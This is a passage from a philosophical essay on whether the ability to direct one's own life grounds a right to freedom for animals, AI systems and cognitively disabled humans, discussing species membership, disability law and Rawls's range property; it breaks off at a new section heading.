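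Griffin held that being an agent takes three things. A person must choose her own path rather than have someone else choose it, which he called autonomy. She needs enough education and resources for the choice to be a real one. And other people must not forcibly stop her from pursuing what she has chosen, which he called liberty. On this account, owning or confining a person is about as clear a violation of human rights as there could be.

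Critics such as John Tasioulas object that agency cannot explain all our human rights. Griffin said that torture violates human rights because it destroys the victim's ability to decide for herself and stick to her decision. But surely much of what is wrong with torture is that it hurts. This is a serious problem for Griffin's theory, but less of one for premise 1, which concerns only the right to freedom. Pain could partly ground a right against torture even if the ability to direct one's life is the ground of a right to be free.

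Griffin requires a much more demanding ability than Gewirth does. Forming a picture of a good life takes something like reflective autonomy, whereas the chimpanzee with her twig only has to want termites to meet Gewirth's standard. Anyone who hopes to free animals with the four-line argument could therefore easily make the mistake of defending premise 1 by describing how people reflect on their values and plan their careers, and then applying the conclusion to an elephant, who does neither. The argument would then be using "can direct its own life" in two different senses.

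Wise, in *Hardly a Revolution* (1998), tried to avoid this problem by arguing that judges never required full Kantian autonomy in human beings, a standard that would protect far too few people. He argued that judges instead protect a lesser "realistic autonomy", which fits our ordinary idea of an autonomous person. The law supports him to the extent that adults who never examine their desires still keep their freedom. An opponent can reply that these adults are able to reflect, even if they seldom do.

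### Why species, legal category and origin might not matter

Gewirth's derivation includes an argument for premise 2. Suppose a man says that he has a right to freedom only because he is a human agent. He must then admit that he would have no such right if he belonged to another species. But he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so he would still have to claim the right. By Gewirth's reasoning, being an agent is enough for having the right, whether or not the agent is human. The argument has the same problem as the derivation, because it works only if needing freedom commits an agent to claiming a right to it.

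Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, assume less. Their No-Relevant-Difference Argument has two premises. The first is that if one being deserves a particular degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The second is that some possible AI systems do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect. It follows that some possible AI systems deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to ours.

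The argument leaves open which respects are relevant, so a Kantian can choose rationality and a utilitarian pleasure and pain. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights*, draws an analogy with race, where we can be sure that skin colour does not affect how much consideration someone deserves even if we haven't settled what does. Schwitzgebel and Garza turn the idea into a challenge they call the Difference Test. Anyone who ranks one kind of being above another should be able to name a difference that justifies the ranking, and is open to a suspicion of bias if they can't.

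They do narrow the candidates to psychological and social properties. On their "psycho-social view", only these bear directly on moral status, and what a being is made of matters only through its effects on them. They point out that every well-known modern secular theory of moral status fits this view. They also appeal to science fiction, which they think has taught us to judge robots and aliens by how they think, feel and treat others instead of by their bodies. Fiction is weak evidence here, because a writer can simply stipulate that a robot has feelings, as Asimov does when he tells us that Andrew feels joy. A better argument is that a woman would keep her rights if surgeons replaced a small damaged part of her brain with an artificial part that did the same job. The surgeons could repeat the operation until nothing natural was left, and it is hard to say at which operation she would have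 lost her rights. Someone who thinks her consciousness would fade along the way will not accept the example, but they are then objecting to a psychological difference and not to artificial parts as such.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish persons whom the state creates from persons whom it only recognises. The state creates a company by registering it and may dissolve it. A birth certificate acknowledges someone who is already a person and who remains one even if the government withdraws their papers. If Alexander and Simon are right, the lack of a legal category cannot be a reason to deny that a being is entitled to freedom. They add, however, that what the state recognises in humans is the fact of being human, which strongly supports opponents of the capacity criterion.

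The No-Relevant-Difference Argument cannot fully replace premise 2, partly because it covers only beings who match us in *every* relevant respect. An elephant does not, and neither would an AI system with a mind much stranger than Andrew's. To argue for the elephant's freedom, a defender also needs premise 1, which identifies one respect as the relevant one for freedom, so that the elephant need not be like us in general.

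The other reason is that the psycho-social view counts social relationships as possibly relevant, so an opponent could say that people owe one another freedom as members of a human community, and that outsiders have no share in it. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a Hobbesian who thinks that humans and visiting aliens would not wrong each other by killing until they had some kind of contract. Relationships do create duties. Parents have to feed their own children and not everybody's. But suppose sailors came across a woman from an island that no outsider had ever contacted. She would have no relationship with them, but it would still be wrong to sell her. If the opponent answers that she belongs to the human community anyway, he seems to be talking about her species. Several philosophers defend species membership as a ground of rights, and their arguments need a separate reply.

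### Treating like cases alike

Premise 3 looks like the safest premise. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that denying it would make ethics implausibly arbitrary. Any two beings are alike in some ways and different in others, so the principle is of no use until we know which similarities count. For this reason, critics usually complain that the premise is safe because it is empty. But premises 1 and 2 identify the similarities that count, so premise 3 only has to rule out accepting a reason in one case and ignoring it in the next.

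Another objection is that equal treatment can mean treating everyone equally badly. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), the philosopher David Gunkel argues that the No-Relevant-Difference Argument works just as well in reverse. If some possible robots are like human beings in every relevant respect, and robots deserve no consideration, then some possible human beings deserve none either.

Schwitzgebel accepts the logic but denies that we could "just as easily" conclude that the human has no rights. The premises show only that either both the human and the robot have rights or neither does. Which conclusion we should draw depends on whether we are more certain that the human has rights or that the robot has none. Few things in ethics are more certain than that at least some humans deserve substantial consideration, so we should extend rights to the robot. He grants that someone could abuse the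 principle if they were surer that robots lack rights than that some group of humans has them. But he thinks people who want to take rights away from a group nearly always have other motives, and would add a comparison with robots as an afterthought at most. This reply is convincing for typical adults, because premise 1 already says that they have a right to freedom. It would be less reassuring if the comparison were with humans whose rights people have often denied.

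Steven Wise distinguishes an argument from liberty and an argument from equality. He holds that a being is entitled to liberty because of "how she is put together", and to equality because she resembles someone who already has the right. The liberty argument doesn't require comparing her with anyone else. A government that enslaved its entire population would treat them all alike and still wrong every one of them. The equality argument depends on what others have, so a legislature could in principle answer it by taking the right away from those who have it.

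In *Hardly a Revolution*, Wise announces three separate arguments from equality:

- Animals with full autonomy should have the same basic rights as humans with full autonomy.
- Animals with less than full autonomy should have such rights in proportion to how closely they approach it.
- Animals with full or substantial autonomy should have the basic rights that the law already gives to humans who have no autonomy at all.

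Only the claim about full autonomy follows from the four-line argument. The claim about proportion needs a further principle, that differences in treatment should be proportional to differences between cases. That principle would give beings with more autonomy a stronger claim than beings with less. Wise also argues from a comparison with humans who have no autonomy. His example is a baby born without most of her brain, who cannot feel anything but still has a right to bodily integrity. He thinks it hard to justify treating her so much better than a parrot. The parrot has more of every mental ability, but the baby is human, so the comparison supports the parrot's claim only if being human is irrelevant. It therefore relies on premise 2 and cannot be used to prove it.

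### How much the conclusion establishes

A good reason may not be enough by itself. One woman is allowed to drive because she has passed her test, but another who has passed is not, because a court has disqualified her. Similarly, typical adults may have a right to freedom because they can both direct their own lives and live peaceably with others. Hubbard's test for artificial persons includes a condition like the second. To reach line 4, a defender must either show that the capacity for self-direction is enough without that condition or treat dangerousness as a reason for limiting the right.

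Limiting the right seems the better option, since that is what we do with human beings. Hart's natural right holds only in the absence of special conditions, and a convicted murderer still has the capacity to direct his life. Alexander and Simon similarly argue that US law could require an off-switch for future AI systems, even those that might qualify as persons. The switch would suspend a system while preserving its state, subject to regular review, just as the law allows quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment. Whether or not the comparison holds, a custodian could keep confining a dangerous being that had a right to freedom, but would have to give a reason.

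With that qualification, the argument makes the capacity sufficient for a right to freedom, but not necessary. The claim that every being that can direct its own life has this right doesn't imply anything about whether a newborn, who can't, has it too. Wise describes the legal position in the same way, writing that judges have long considered autonomy "sufficient for basic rights".

The law's treatment of newborns also looks like evidence against premise 1, because courts protect their liberty even though they have no autonomy. Wise answers in *Hardly a Revolution* that judges use a legal fiction, pretending that newborns have the capacity. That is a strange explanation for one of the law's firmest commitments. It is simpler to suppose that a right to freedom can have more than one ground. Premise 1 allows for this, because it gives the reason typical adults have the right without claiming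 that it is the only possible reason.

### What it would take to make the capacity necessary

Anyone who argues that this capacity is necessary for a right to freedom has to add a fifth premise, that nothing else can give a being that right. Philosophers have reached this premise in several ways.

Hart used the will theory of rights to argue from capacity to a right to freedom. The Pomona College notes infer from this theory that animals and babies have no rights. Hart did not think this made it permissible to mistreat them, so his theory leaves open whether anyone may own a baby.

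Others hold that rights belong only to members of a moral community. The handbook chapter *Animal Rights* quotes Carl Cohen's claim that animals cannot possess rights because they are not morally self-legislative. It groups him with Kant, who thought we may do as we like with irrational animals, and with contract theorists such as Peter Carruthers, who reserve rights for beings able to take part in a social contract. The chapter replies that a being without these abilities may have no duties, and may lack particular rights such as the right to give informed consent, but can still have rights that reflect its own needs. This seems right, since we don't blame a toddler for biting her brother but still think she has a right not to be sold.

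Cohen requires moral autonomy, which is much more than wanting things and pursuing them. He would reject line 4 for a chimpanzee as firmly as he would reject rights for a mouse. So the ability that one author calls sufficient may not be the one that another calls necessary, and a reader who confuses the two abilities will think the authors agree more than they do.

Griffin added the fifth premise for human rights. He thought that human rights protect only normative agency, so he concluded that infants and people with advanced dementia do not have them, although we have weighty obligations towards both. Alexander and Simon add a similar premise for machines, but they do not require human beings to pass any such test. They say that people usually cite sentience and the capacity for self-governance as criteria for being a natural person, and that it would be unreasonable to recognise an AI system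 as a person unless it met some or all of these criteria.

Wise is unclear about whether an animal needs practical autonomy to have legal rights. He writes that animals in his lowest category are not entitled to any legal rights, which suggests that it does. A few paragraphs later, he says that an animal without practical autonomy might still have rights as a matter of equality. The statements are consistent only if the first is about liberty alone, and he should have said so.

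Some philosophers also deny the fifth premise because they think a lesser capacity is enough. According to *Animal Rights*, Korsgaard, who treats animals as ends in themselves, also gives sentient animals a right to freedom, and Gary Francione holds that sentience is the only characteristic relevant to a right not to be treated as a resource. *Artificial Persons* (2026) calls the related view that sentience at least suffices for moral status "sentientism", and suggests that persons deserve more than sentience alone can give them. If Korsgaard is right, a mouse that could never form a plan has a claim to be free, though all four lines of the argument from capacity could still be true.

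## Species membership and human beings who lack the capacity

Imagine a boy born with a profound intellectual disability. He smiles at his mother's voice and cries when he is cold, but he will never make a plan or have a view about who should be in charge of him. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to sell him. If he has a right not to be sold, it can't come from an ability to direct his own life, because he has no such ability.

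Philosophers have built the argument from marginal cases on examples like this one. Applied to freedom, it has two parts:

1. Some human beings lack the capacity to desire and pursue autonomy.
2. Those human beings have a right to freedom.
3. Therefore, the capacity is not necessary for a right to freedom.
4. If some lesser capacity gives them the right, some animals have that capacity too.
5. Therefore, if a lesser capacity gives them the right, those animals also have a right to freedom.

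Most published versions of the argument move directly to animals. Scott Wilson's version, quoted by Aalto-Heinilä, is that if we are justified in attributing some moral property to infants and severely disabled people, we are likewise justified in attributing it to animals. Tom Regan's version adds that if the most reasonable test for having rights includes all these human beings, it will also include some animals. The step about human beings is better kept separate from the step about animals, because someone can accept line 3 and still resist line 5 by saying that the boy's right comes from his being human and not from any capacity.

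Lines 1 to 3 refute the claim that the capacity is necessary, but not the claim that it is sufficient. Asimov's judge could accept the whole argument without changing his ruling on Andrew.

Many people dislike the name "argument from marginal cases" because it calls human beings marginal, and some writers now prefer "the argument from species overlap". Others object to comparing people with severe cognitive impairments to animals at all. Aalto-Heinilä cites Gerald O'Brien, who points out that many cultures classed such people as brutes, that carnivals exhibited disabled people, and that the Nazis used animal metaphors to justify eugenic measures against them. Philosophers who make the comparison usually want to help animals, but they cannot control how other people use it.

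This worry is about treatment as well as manners, because we could achieve consistency by treating the humans worse. In 1980 Peter Singer wrote that, under what he called the replaceability argument, a fatal experiment on a child with such a disability would not be wrong if another child could be conceived to take its place. R. G. Frey thought that if we continue to experiment on animals, we must be ready to consider using some human beings too. Jeff McMahan thinks most, but not all, of the change should be in how we treat animals. Most defenders of animals, including Regan, reject any lowering of human status. They treat line 2 as more certain than any theory that conflicts with it, which seems right.

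The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* confines the debate to "radical" cognitive disability, which limits or prevents the development of abilities such as self-consciousness and practical reasoning. Few philosophers deny that people with mild or moderate disabilities have these abilities. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that we have no reason to assume that anyone is radically disabled in this sense. McMahan replies that since the brain develops gradually, its development has very probably stopped in some people before these abilities appeared. Even if he is right, it is very hard to know whether a particular person is one of them, especially if she cannot speak. But newborn babies are enough to make line 1 true, whoever is right about radical disability.

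### Accepting the exclusion

James Griffin denied line 2, at least for human rights. He held that infants have no human rights and acquire them in stages as they become agents, though he also thought that we have weighty obligations towards infants. Hillel Steiner, a will theorist, holds that what we call children's rights belong to the people, typically officials, who can enforce adults' duties towards children.

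Under the will theory, whoever holds a right can waive the duty that goes with it. If an official holds the right that nobody sell a baby, and agrees to a sale, it is hard to see whose right the buyer has violated. Yet we want to say that the buyer has wronged the baby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* makes a similar point about killing. Parents' grief is a strong reason not to kill their infant, but it is not a reason for the infant's own sake.

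Griffin could answer that we owe the baby herself a duty as strict as the duty not to enslave her mother. But then he would be granting her a right to freedom in all but name. If the duty is weaker, or if enough benefit to other people could outweigh it, he would have to say when it would be permissible to sell her.

### Lowering the bar, and counting potential

Some philosophers keep a capacity test but choose a capacity that more human beings have. Kittay has suggested the ability to give and receive love, and Agnieszka Jaworska the ability to care about something. Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum also propose an individual's ability to take part in incomplete versions of what adults do, with help from someone who is raising them. For example, a toddler who "helps" her father cook is learning to share a project that she could not carry out alone. These abilities seem closer to what we value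 in people than skill at abstract reasoning is. But a test based on any of them will probably exclude some human beings, and a test based on the ability to love may well include some dogs.

The obvious way to include infants is to count their potential. A newborn cannot direct her own life, but she will be able to if nothing goes wrong. Joel Feinberg objected that potentially qualifying for a right doesn't give anyone that right, since a potential president of the United States has no right to command the military. Likewise, a child is a potential adult but has no right to vote.

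Feinberg's objection is correct, but a defender of potential can make the weaker claim that we seem to hold some things in trust for a child. We give music lessons and scholarships to children who might become great musicians, and we would wrong a child if we never prepared her to vote. A right not to be owned could also be held in trust, because a girl sold at birth would still have an owner when she became able to run her own life.

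The potential for autonomy explains well why we may not sell ordinary babies, but it doesn't help the boy who will never be able to make a plan, or a baby girl with an incurable disease who will die before her first birthday. If an undiscovered cure were enough to give the boy this potential, an imagined treatment that made dogs autonomous would give it to dogs too. Potential also gives early human foetuses the same claim as newborns, which some people will welcome and others will regard as a refutation.

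### The kind of being one is

Carl Cohen thought that rights belong only to beings capable of moral self-government, but he held that human beings who lack this capacity still have rights, because they are members of a kind that governs itself by moral reasons. John Finnis, a philosopher in the natural-law tradition, which bases ethics on human nature and its goods, reaches a similar conclusion. He holds that a person is a being with a rational nature, and that people keep this nature even when a disability prevents them from expressing it.

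The most direct defence of species membership grants rights to every member of a species whose members are typically rational. It has two advantages over simply asserting that humans matter more. It would apply to other species too, so if Martians were typically rational, a disabled Martian would have the same rights as a disabled human being. It also fits how we think about misfortune. Being unable to speak is a misfortune for a boy but not for a rabbit, and we can explain the difference only by what is normal for boys and for rabbits.

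Even so, it is hard to explain why an individual's moral status should depend on abilities that others in his group have and he lacks. We don't let someone drive just because most people in her family drive well. McMahan imagines that scientists make some chimpanzees as intelligent as we are, and that these "Superchimps" come to outnumber the ordinary ones. Rationality would then be normal for chimpanzees, so the argument implies that an ordinary chimpanzee in a distant forest would gain a higher moral status although nothing about her had changed.

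Cohen and Finnis could reply that a kind is not a statistical average. They would then have to say what makes someone a member of a rational kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma. If members must be able to become rational, the boy is not a member. If having human parents or human genes is enough, he is a member, but it is unclear why genes should matter morally when they have not produced the abilities that make the kind important. Matthew Liao accepts the second option and holds that having the genetic basis for moral agency is sufficient for full moral status. He still has to explain why a genetic basis matters, and he also has to extend that status to nearly all human embryos.

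People who believe in rational natures will say that this dilemma leaves them out, since a rational nature is neither an ability nor a set of genes. Their position is consistent, but it relies on a disputed metaphysical claim, so it will not persuade many people who do not already accept that claim.

### What one might have been

The philosopher Shelly Kagan tried to defend something close to the common view without appealing to natures. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), he says he long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but had begun to doubt it. Singer compares favouring our own species with racism and sexism, and argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration. Kagan replies with an example of two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and one justly punished for a horrible crime. Many of us think the innocent prisoner's suffering matters more. If that is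 right, equal interests do not always count equally, and a speciesist can say that species is another exception.

Singer answered that we can justify punishment by its effects, such as deterring future crimes. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, points out that this doesn't address Kagan's example, which is about how much a guilty person's pain matters, not whether to punish him. Jaquet's own argument against speciesism is that species is a merely biological property, like eye colour, and that such properties make no difference to how much consideration a being deserves. This argument is better, but people who think species membership matters morally often deny that "human" is a merely biological word in ethics.

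Kagan's own proposal is "modal personism". A person, in his sense, is a being who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A modal person is not a person and can't become one, but could have been one. If an injury in infancy stopped a boy's development, he could have been a person, whereas a rabbit with similar abilities could not have been. Kagan thinks this gives the boy a higher moral status than the rabbit, but he admits he isn't confident that the view can be defended.

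In his reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) accepts that modal personism is not a form of speciesism, but says that natural-law ethicists commonly defend such a view and that it already has an extensive critical literature. BioEdge's *Peter Singer under fire, again* quotes him comparing it to their case against abortion and against euthanasia for profoundly disabled people. The views are certainly similar, since neither Finnis nor Kagan relies on what the boy can do. But Finnis thinks that the boy has a rational nature, while Kagan claims only that the boy's life might have gone differently. And Kagan's view is not mistaken just because others already defend a similar one.

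DeGrazia's *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* (2016) has a better objection. If a kicker narrowly misses a field goal, his team's supporters may reasonably regret it more than if he had missed by a wide margin, but his team gets no points for what he could have done. Similarly, we may regret that the boy never became a person, but it doesn't follow that he has a higher status because he could have been one. DeGrazia also imagines two infants born without the parts of the brain that consciousness requires, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of a genetic cause. Kagan allows that a being's genes may be essential to it, and if so, only the first infant could have been a person. Under modal personism, the first infant would then have a higher status than the second, though they are alike in every way that they or anyone caring for them could notice.

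McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, asks why Kagan leaves out beings who can still become persons. It would be odd if losing the chance to become a person raised a being's status. But if Kagan includes these beings, a late foetus, which is close to becoming a person, might count for more than a severely disabled adult with similar abilities. McMahan and DeGrazia both add that if scientists learned to enhance dogs gradually, dogs could become persons too, and the view would no longer favour human beings. Kagan can avoid some of these results by keeping his narrow definition, but he would need an independent reason for it.

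### Fellowship with other human beings

Potential, kind and modal personism all appeal to something about the boy himself. Other philosophers think we should look at his relations with us.

Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. When people treat a boy who lacks the capacity for autonomy as worthless, she argues, they also deny the worth of his mother's care for him. A merit of her view is that it fits how his mother would explain why he matters. She would say that he is her son, not that he belongs to a typically rational species. However, a young chimpanzee is also some mother's child. Unless Kittay can explain why only human mothers count, she has not defended a special status for human beings.

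Cora Diamond, in her 1978 essay "Eating Meat and Eating People", thought the whole search for a status-giving property was obtuse. We do not eat our dead, or amputated limbs, even when doing so would violate nobody's rights. According to Diamond, this practice, like naming people and holding funerals for them, is part of how we come to have the idea of a human being. "Human" in this sense is a moral idea, not a biological classification, so Jaquet's argument does not apply to it. Diamond was a vegetarian, and she thought we could come to see animals as fellow creatures in a similar way.

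In "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings rank above or below other creatures, and that we care about human beings because we are human. He thought this differs from racism because "he's a human being" can be a reason by itself, while a racist usually feels he has to add a further claim, such as that members of the other race are stupid. Williams imagined benevolent and highly intelligent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that someone who found their reasoning impressive and offered to help them would have forgotten which side he was on.

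Williams was surely right that we may defend ourselves against such aliens. But if loyalty to one's own species were all that mattered, aliens who wanted to keep us in cages could appeal to it too. We could fight them, but we couldn't say that they were wronging us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the central problem for all accounts based on special relationships. A parent has a special reason not to kill his own child, but the child's moral status should give everyone a reason, including strangers and Martians.

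This problem also affects more recent versions. *The Value of Relationships*, a February 2025 review on the IACL-AIDC Blog, maintains that moral value comes from caring for one another as vulnerable beings, not from intelligence or species. Taken literally, this would seem to give a much-loved dog more value than a hermit nobody has visited for years. A defender could say that the hermit matters because he can have caring relationships, but that would be another capacity test.

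*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* suggests that Kittay and McMahan both rely on deep convictions about who must belong among moral equals, and that philosophers should discuss those convictions instead of trying to prove one side right. This seems too pessimistic about what argument can do. The convictions are deep, but the examples of the Superchimps and the aliens show what each of them commits us to, which gives people some reason to revise them.

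### Membership in a society

Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, objects on more practical grounds that the argument from marginal cases derives rights from capacities far too quickly. Suppose some parrots can learn as much language as a disabled child who will never get beyond the level of a toddler. The child has a right to be taught to talk. If rights depended only on capacities, the parrots would have the same right, which is absurd, because a normal life requires human language for the child but not for a parrot.

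Anderson also argues that toddlers have a right to food and shelter but wild dolphins do not, even if dolphins are at least as clever as toddlers. She explains this by distinguishing rights to provision from rights against aggression. Anyone can refrain from attacking a dolphin, but somebody has to be responsible for feeding a toddler, and only a society can decide who that is. Children become members of a society by being born to members. Pets and zoo animals also become members, because their owners have left them with no other way to live.

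Anderson's third condition is that a being can have substantial rights against us only if we could possibly live at peace with it, by cooperating or by staying apart. House rats fail this condition because they will not negotiate or move out, so she concludes that we may kill them despite their considerable capacities.

This account explains much that the simpler ones can't, but it helps less with the boy than it appears to. He can't adjust his behaviour to other people's demands any better than a rat can. Anderson includes him because human beings are by nature fit to live with one another, and that is a claim about his species. Like Cohen, she therefore has to explain why the nature of the group should determine the rights of a member who lacks it.

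Anderson has another explanation, based on what she calls animal dignity. If relatives visit a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease and find her naked and eating from a bowl on the floor, they will be shocked, even if she is healthy and content, because her carers have degraded her. Dressing a dog and feeding it with a spoon, however, would make a mockery of it. What dignity requires therefore depends on a being's species, and the woman is still human even though she can no longer recognise herself.

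### The kind owner

These defences may all explain why we should look after the boy, but we could look after him without leaving him free. To see which defences also support his freedom, suppose a wealthy couple buy him at birth. They are gentle, he is comfortable for the rest of his life, and he never knows that they own him.

Griffin's weighty obligations towards infants don't obviously rule this out. If they are obligations of care, the couple have met them. An appeal to potential would explain what was wrong with buying an ordinary baby, but it doesn't apply to this boy. Kagan's theory implies that the boy's interests count for more than a rabbit's, but the couple serve his interests very well. Williams gives us a reason to side with the boy against aliens, but slave owners usually knew that their slaves were human and owned them anyway. Anderson's account of social membership supports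 a right to food and care but not a right to be free, because it counts pets as members of society and pets still have owners.

The argument from kind implies that buying the boy is wrong. If he has the rights that go with a rational nature, he has the same right as anyone else not to be property. Kittay can also condemn the purchase, on the grounds that a child is somebody's son and can't also be merchandise. Diamond and Anderson can say that putting a price on the boy treats him as livestock, which is degrading whether or not he understands it. Their explanation is perhaps the most natural, but it depends on what a practice means to the people who take part in it, and in ancient Rome buying a baby did not mean what it means to us. Diamond would have to say that the Romans failed to see what a human being is, and it is not obvious that her account lets her say this.

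Species membership can therefore be a ground of freedom, but only for someone who accepts either rational natures or a moral conception of humanity that does not vary with custom. Anderson also suggests that some animals have a claim to freedom because of their species. Life among human beings would be bad for many wild animals, so they can have a right not to be brought into human society, a right she says no human has.

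### Disability law

Even if nobody owns the boy, someone will still have to decide where he lives and what medical treatment he gets when he grows up. *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality* argues that people can agree on how society treats those with cognitive disabilities unjustly without first agreeing that everyone has equal moral status. Lawyers have had to work this way because they could not wait for philosophers to agree.

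Most legal systems have let adults make their own binding decisions only if they had the mental ability to do so. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, removes this condition. Under it, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them the support they need to exercise it. Disabled people had an unusually large part in drafting the treaty. According to Lucy Series, whom Aalto-Heinilä quotes, their organisations resisted the language of vulnerability, and protection is not among the treaty's general principles.

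The committee that monitors the treaty interpreted it in General Comment No. 1 (2014), which distinguishes mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is a person's skill in making decisions, which varies from one person to another. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to act on them, for example by signing a contract. The committee held that a lack of mental capacity is never a legitimate reason to deny legal capacity. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on their own view of the person's best interests.

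By contrast, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales uses a functional test of whether someone can make a particular decision at a particular time. The Act presumes that every adult has capacity, and an unwise decision alone doesn't show otherwise. Suppose a woman with a learning disability wants to leave her care home and live with her boyfriend. An assessor checks whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. If she can't do one of these things because of an impairment of her mind or brain, even with help, someone else decides in her best interests. That person must consider her wishes but may overrule them.

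The committee objects to functional tests because states apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and because the tests rest on the assumption that the inner workings of the human mind can be assessed. The first objection is stronger. A woman without any impairment might be just as unable to weigh the facts about her boyfriend because she is infatuated with him, yet the Act would leave her free to move in with him. The second objection would also rule out deciding whether a killing was intentional, since courts have to assess people's minds to do so.

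The committee's alternative is supported decision-making. Supporters give the woman information in a form she can use, help her understand the possible consequences, and help her tell others what she has decided, but the decision remains hers. They might show her pictures of the flat or arrange for her to spend a weekend there. The Mental Capacity Act also requires people to offer such help before concluding that she lacks capacity, so the two systems differ mainly in what happens when the help is not enough.

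Aalto-Heinilä uses this model to attack the argument from marginal cases. She says the argument treats autonomy as something an individual has or lacks on her own, whereas everyone's autonomy depends on other people. We learn to trust our own wishes because someone cared for us when we were small, and as adults we ask friends to check our spelling and talk us through a change of job. She thinks that with enough support, even profoundly disabled people can make choices, so they can have rights as will theorists understand them. If she is right, line 1 of the argument would be true of far fewer people.

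For many people with intellectual disabilities, she is clearly right. Regan once wrote that "morons" are not autonomous, using what was once a technical term for people with an IQ between 50 and 75. That is hard to believe of people who can, with some help, choose where to live and whom to live with. Some of the people philosophers have called marginal cases were probably never examples of line 1.

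The argument is much weaker for the boy. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a supporter to a prosthesis, which does the work of a missing limb without replacing the person. David Wasserman and McMahan reply that if the supporter does all the thinking, it is hard to see how the thinking can be the boy's. Aalto-Heinilä says that supporters can watch such a person in a friendly way until they understand his gestures. They may well learn that he likes music and hates baths, but they must still work out what to do from these preferences. A patient keeper could learn similar things about a chimpanzee. If having preferences that others can interpret is enough for the boy's autonomy, it is enough for the chimpanzee's, and Aalto-Heinilä's defence no longer separates human beings from animals.

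The committee's reading of Article 12, which is not legally binding, has other critics. Series suspects that many states would have refused to ratify the treaty if that reading were binding. Some people need protection from their own decisions. A man in a manic episode, for example, may want to give away his house, though when well he would beg his family to stop him. The phrase "will and preferences" does not settle his case, because what he wants now conflicts with what he has always wanted. Support can also conceal control, because a supporter who has quietly steered a decision can say that the other person made it. When an official decides in someone's best interests, a court can ask the official for reasons.

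Some countries have reformed their laws more than others. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, most of which came into force in 2023, replaced wardship for adults with several levels of support but kept a functional test of capacity.

Under both the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities and English law, people have a right to liberty without having to pass a test of capacity. Under Article 14 of the Convention, a disability can never justify depriving someone of liberty. English law is less strict and allows a care home to confine a resident who cannot decide for herself where to live. But the home needs legal authority to do so, and someone can challenge the confinement in court on her behalf, even if she does not understand what a court is.

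## Equal freedom when the capacity comes in degrees

Some adults who can clearly direct their own lives do it much better than others. One person makes sensible plans and sticks to them, while another forgets what he decided a few days earlier. If people have a right to freedom because they can form and pursue plans, then people with more of that ability would seem to have a greater right to it. Hardly anyone believes this, so a defender of the capacity criterion has to explain why it doesn't follow.

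Suppose we could measure the ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and that Tom scores 0.6, Ruth 0.8 and Priya 0.95. (Unlike Steven Wise's numbers, these are amounts of the ability.) It is hard to say what 60% of a right not to be owned would be, since other people either can sell Tom or can't. But a right can be stronger or weaker, depending on how much harm to others would justify overriding it. Suppose officials fighting an epidemic may lock up a person with a perfect score only if this prevents at least 100 units of harm. Under a proportional rule, the threshold is 60 units for Tom, 80 for Ruth and 95 for Priya. If locking up any one of them would prevent 70 units, the officials may lock up Tom but not the other two, just because he is worse at planning.

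Under a threshold rule set at 0.5, the officials need 100 units in all three cases. But Sam, who scores 0.49, gets no right from his ability, although his score is much closer to Tom's than Tom's is to Priya's.

Richard Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, names the Singer Problem after Peter Singer, who had pressed it. The problem is to find a principle that ranks human beings above other animals because of their mental abilities, but ranks all persons equally even though they differ in those abilities.

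### Points inside a circle

The best-known defence of a threshold is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Rawls holds that we owe equal justice to moral persons, who are capable of a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. The first is expressed in a rational plan of life, and the second is a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. People have these two capacities to different degrees, so he bases equality on what he calls a range property. Being inside a circle is a range property, because points near the centre and points near the edge are all equally inside it. In the same way, everyone who has the two capacities to a certain minimum degree is equally a moral person.

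Rawls treats any ability above the minimum as a natural asset like strength or a good ear. An unusually impartial woman may become a judge and enjoy the advantages of the office, if the arrangement also benefits the worst off, but she has no more basic liberty than the people she tries. Rawls says that reaching the minimum is sufficient for equal justice and leaves open whether it is necessary. A sense of justice is a demanding requirement, and a chimpanzee who satisfies Gewirth's standard would probably fail it. But one could use a range property with any capacity, including practical autonomy.

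Rawls thought the idea of a range property too obvious for people to have overlooked, so he asked why they still suppose that natural differences threaten equality. He answered that they assume we ought to maximise something. If we had to maximise satisfaction, and Priya got more satisfaction from her freedom than Tom did from his, we would have a reason to give her more freedom. Without a duty to maximise, we don't need to look for such differences. This explains one source of the pressure towards unequal rights well, but another remains. The four-line argument for the capacity criterion doesn't require us to maximise anything, but it makes an ability the reason for a right, and having more of that ability usually strengthens the case for the right.

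He also objects that if abler people had stronger claims, those claims would depend on luck in the distribution of talents. That is true, but reaching the minimum also depends on luck. Rawls accepts this and says it is the only such contingency that is decisive in his theory.

### Arneson's objection

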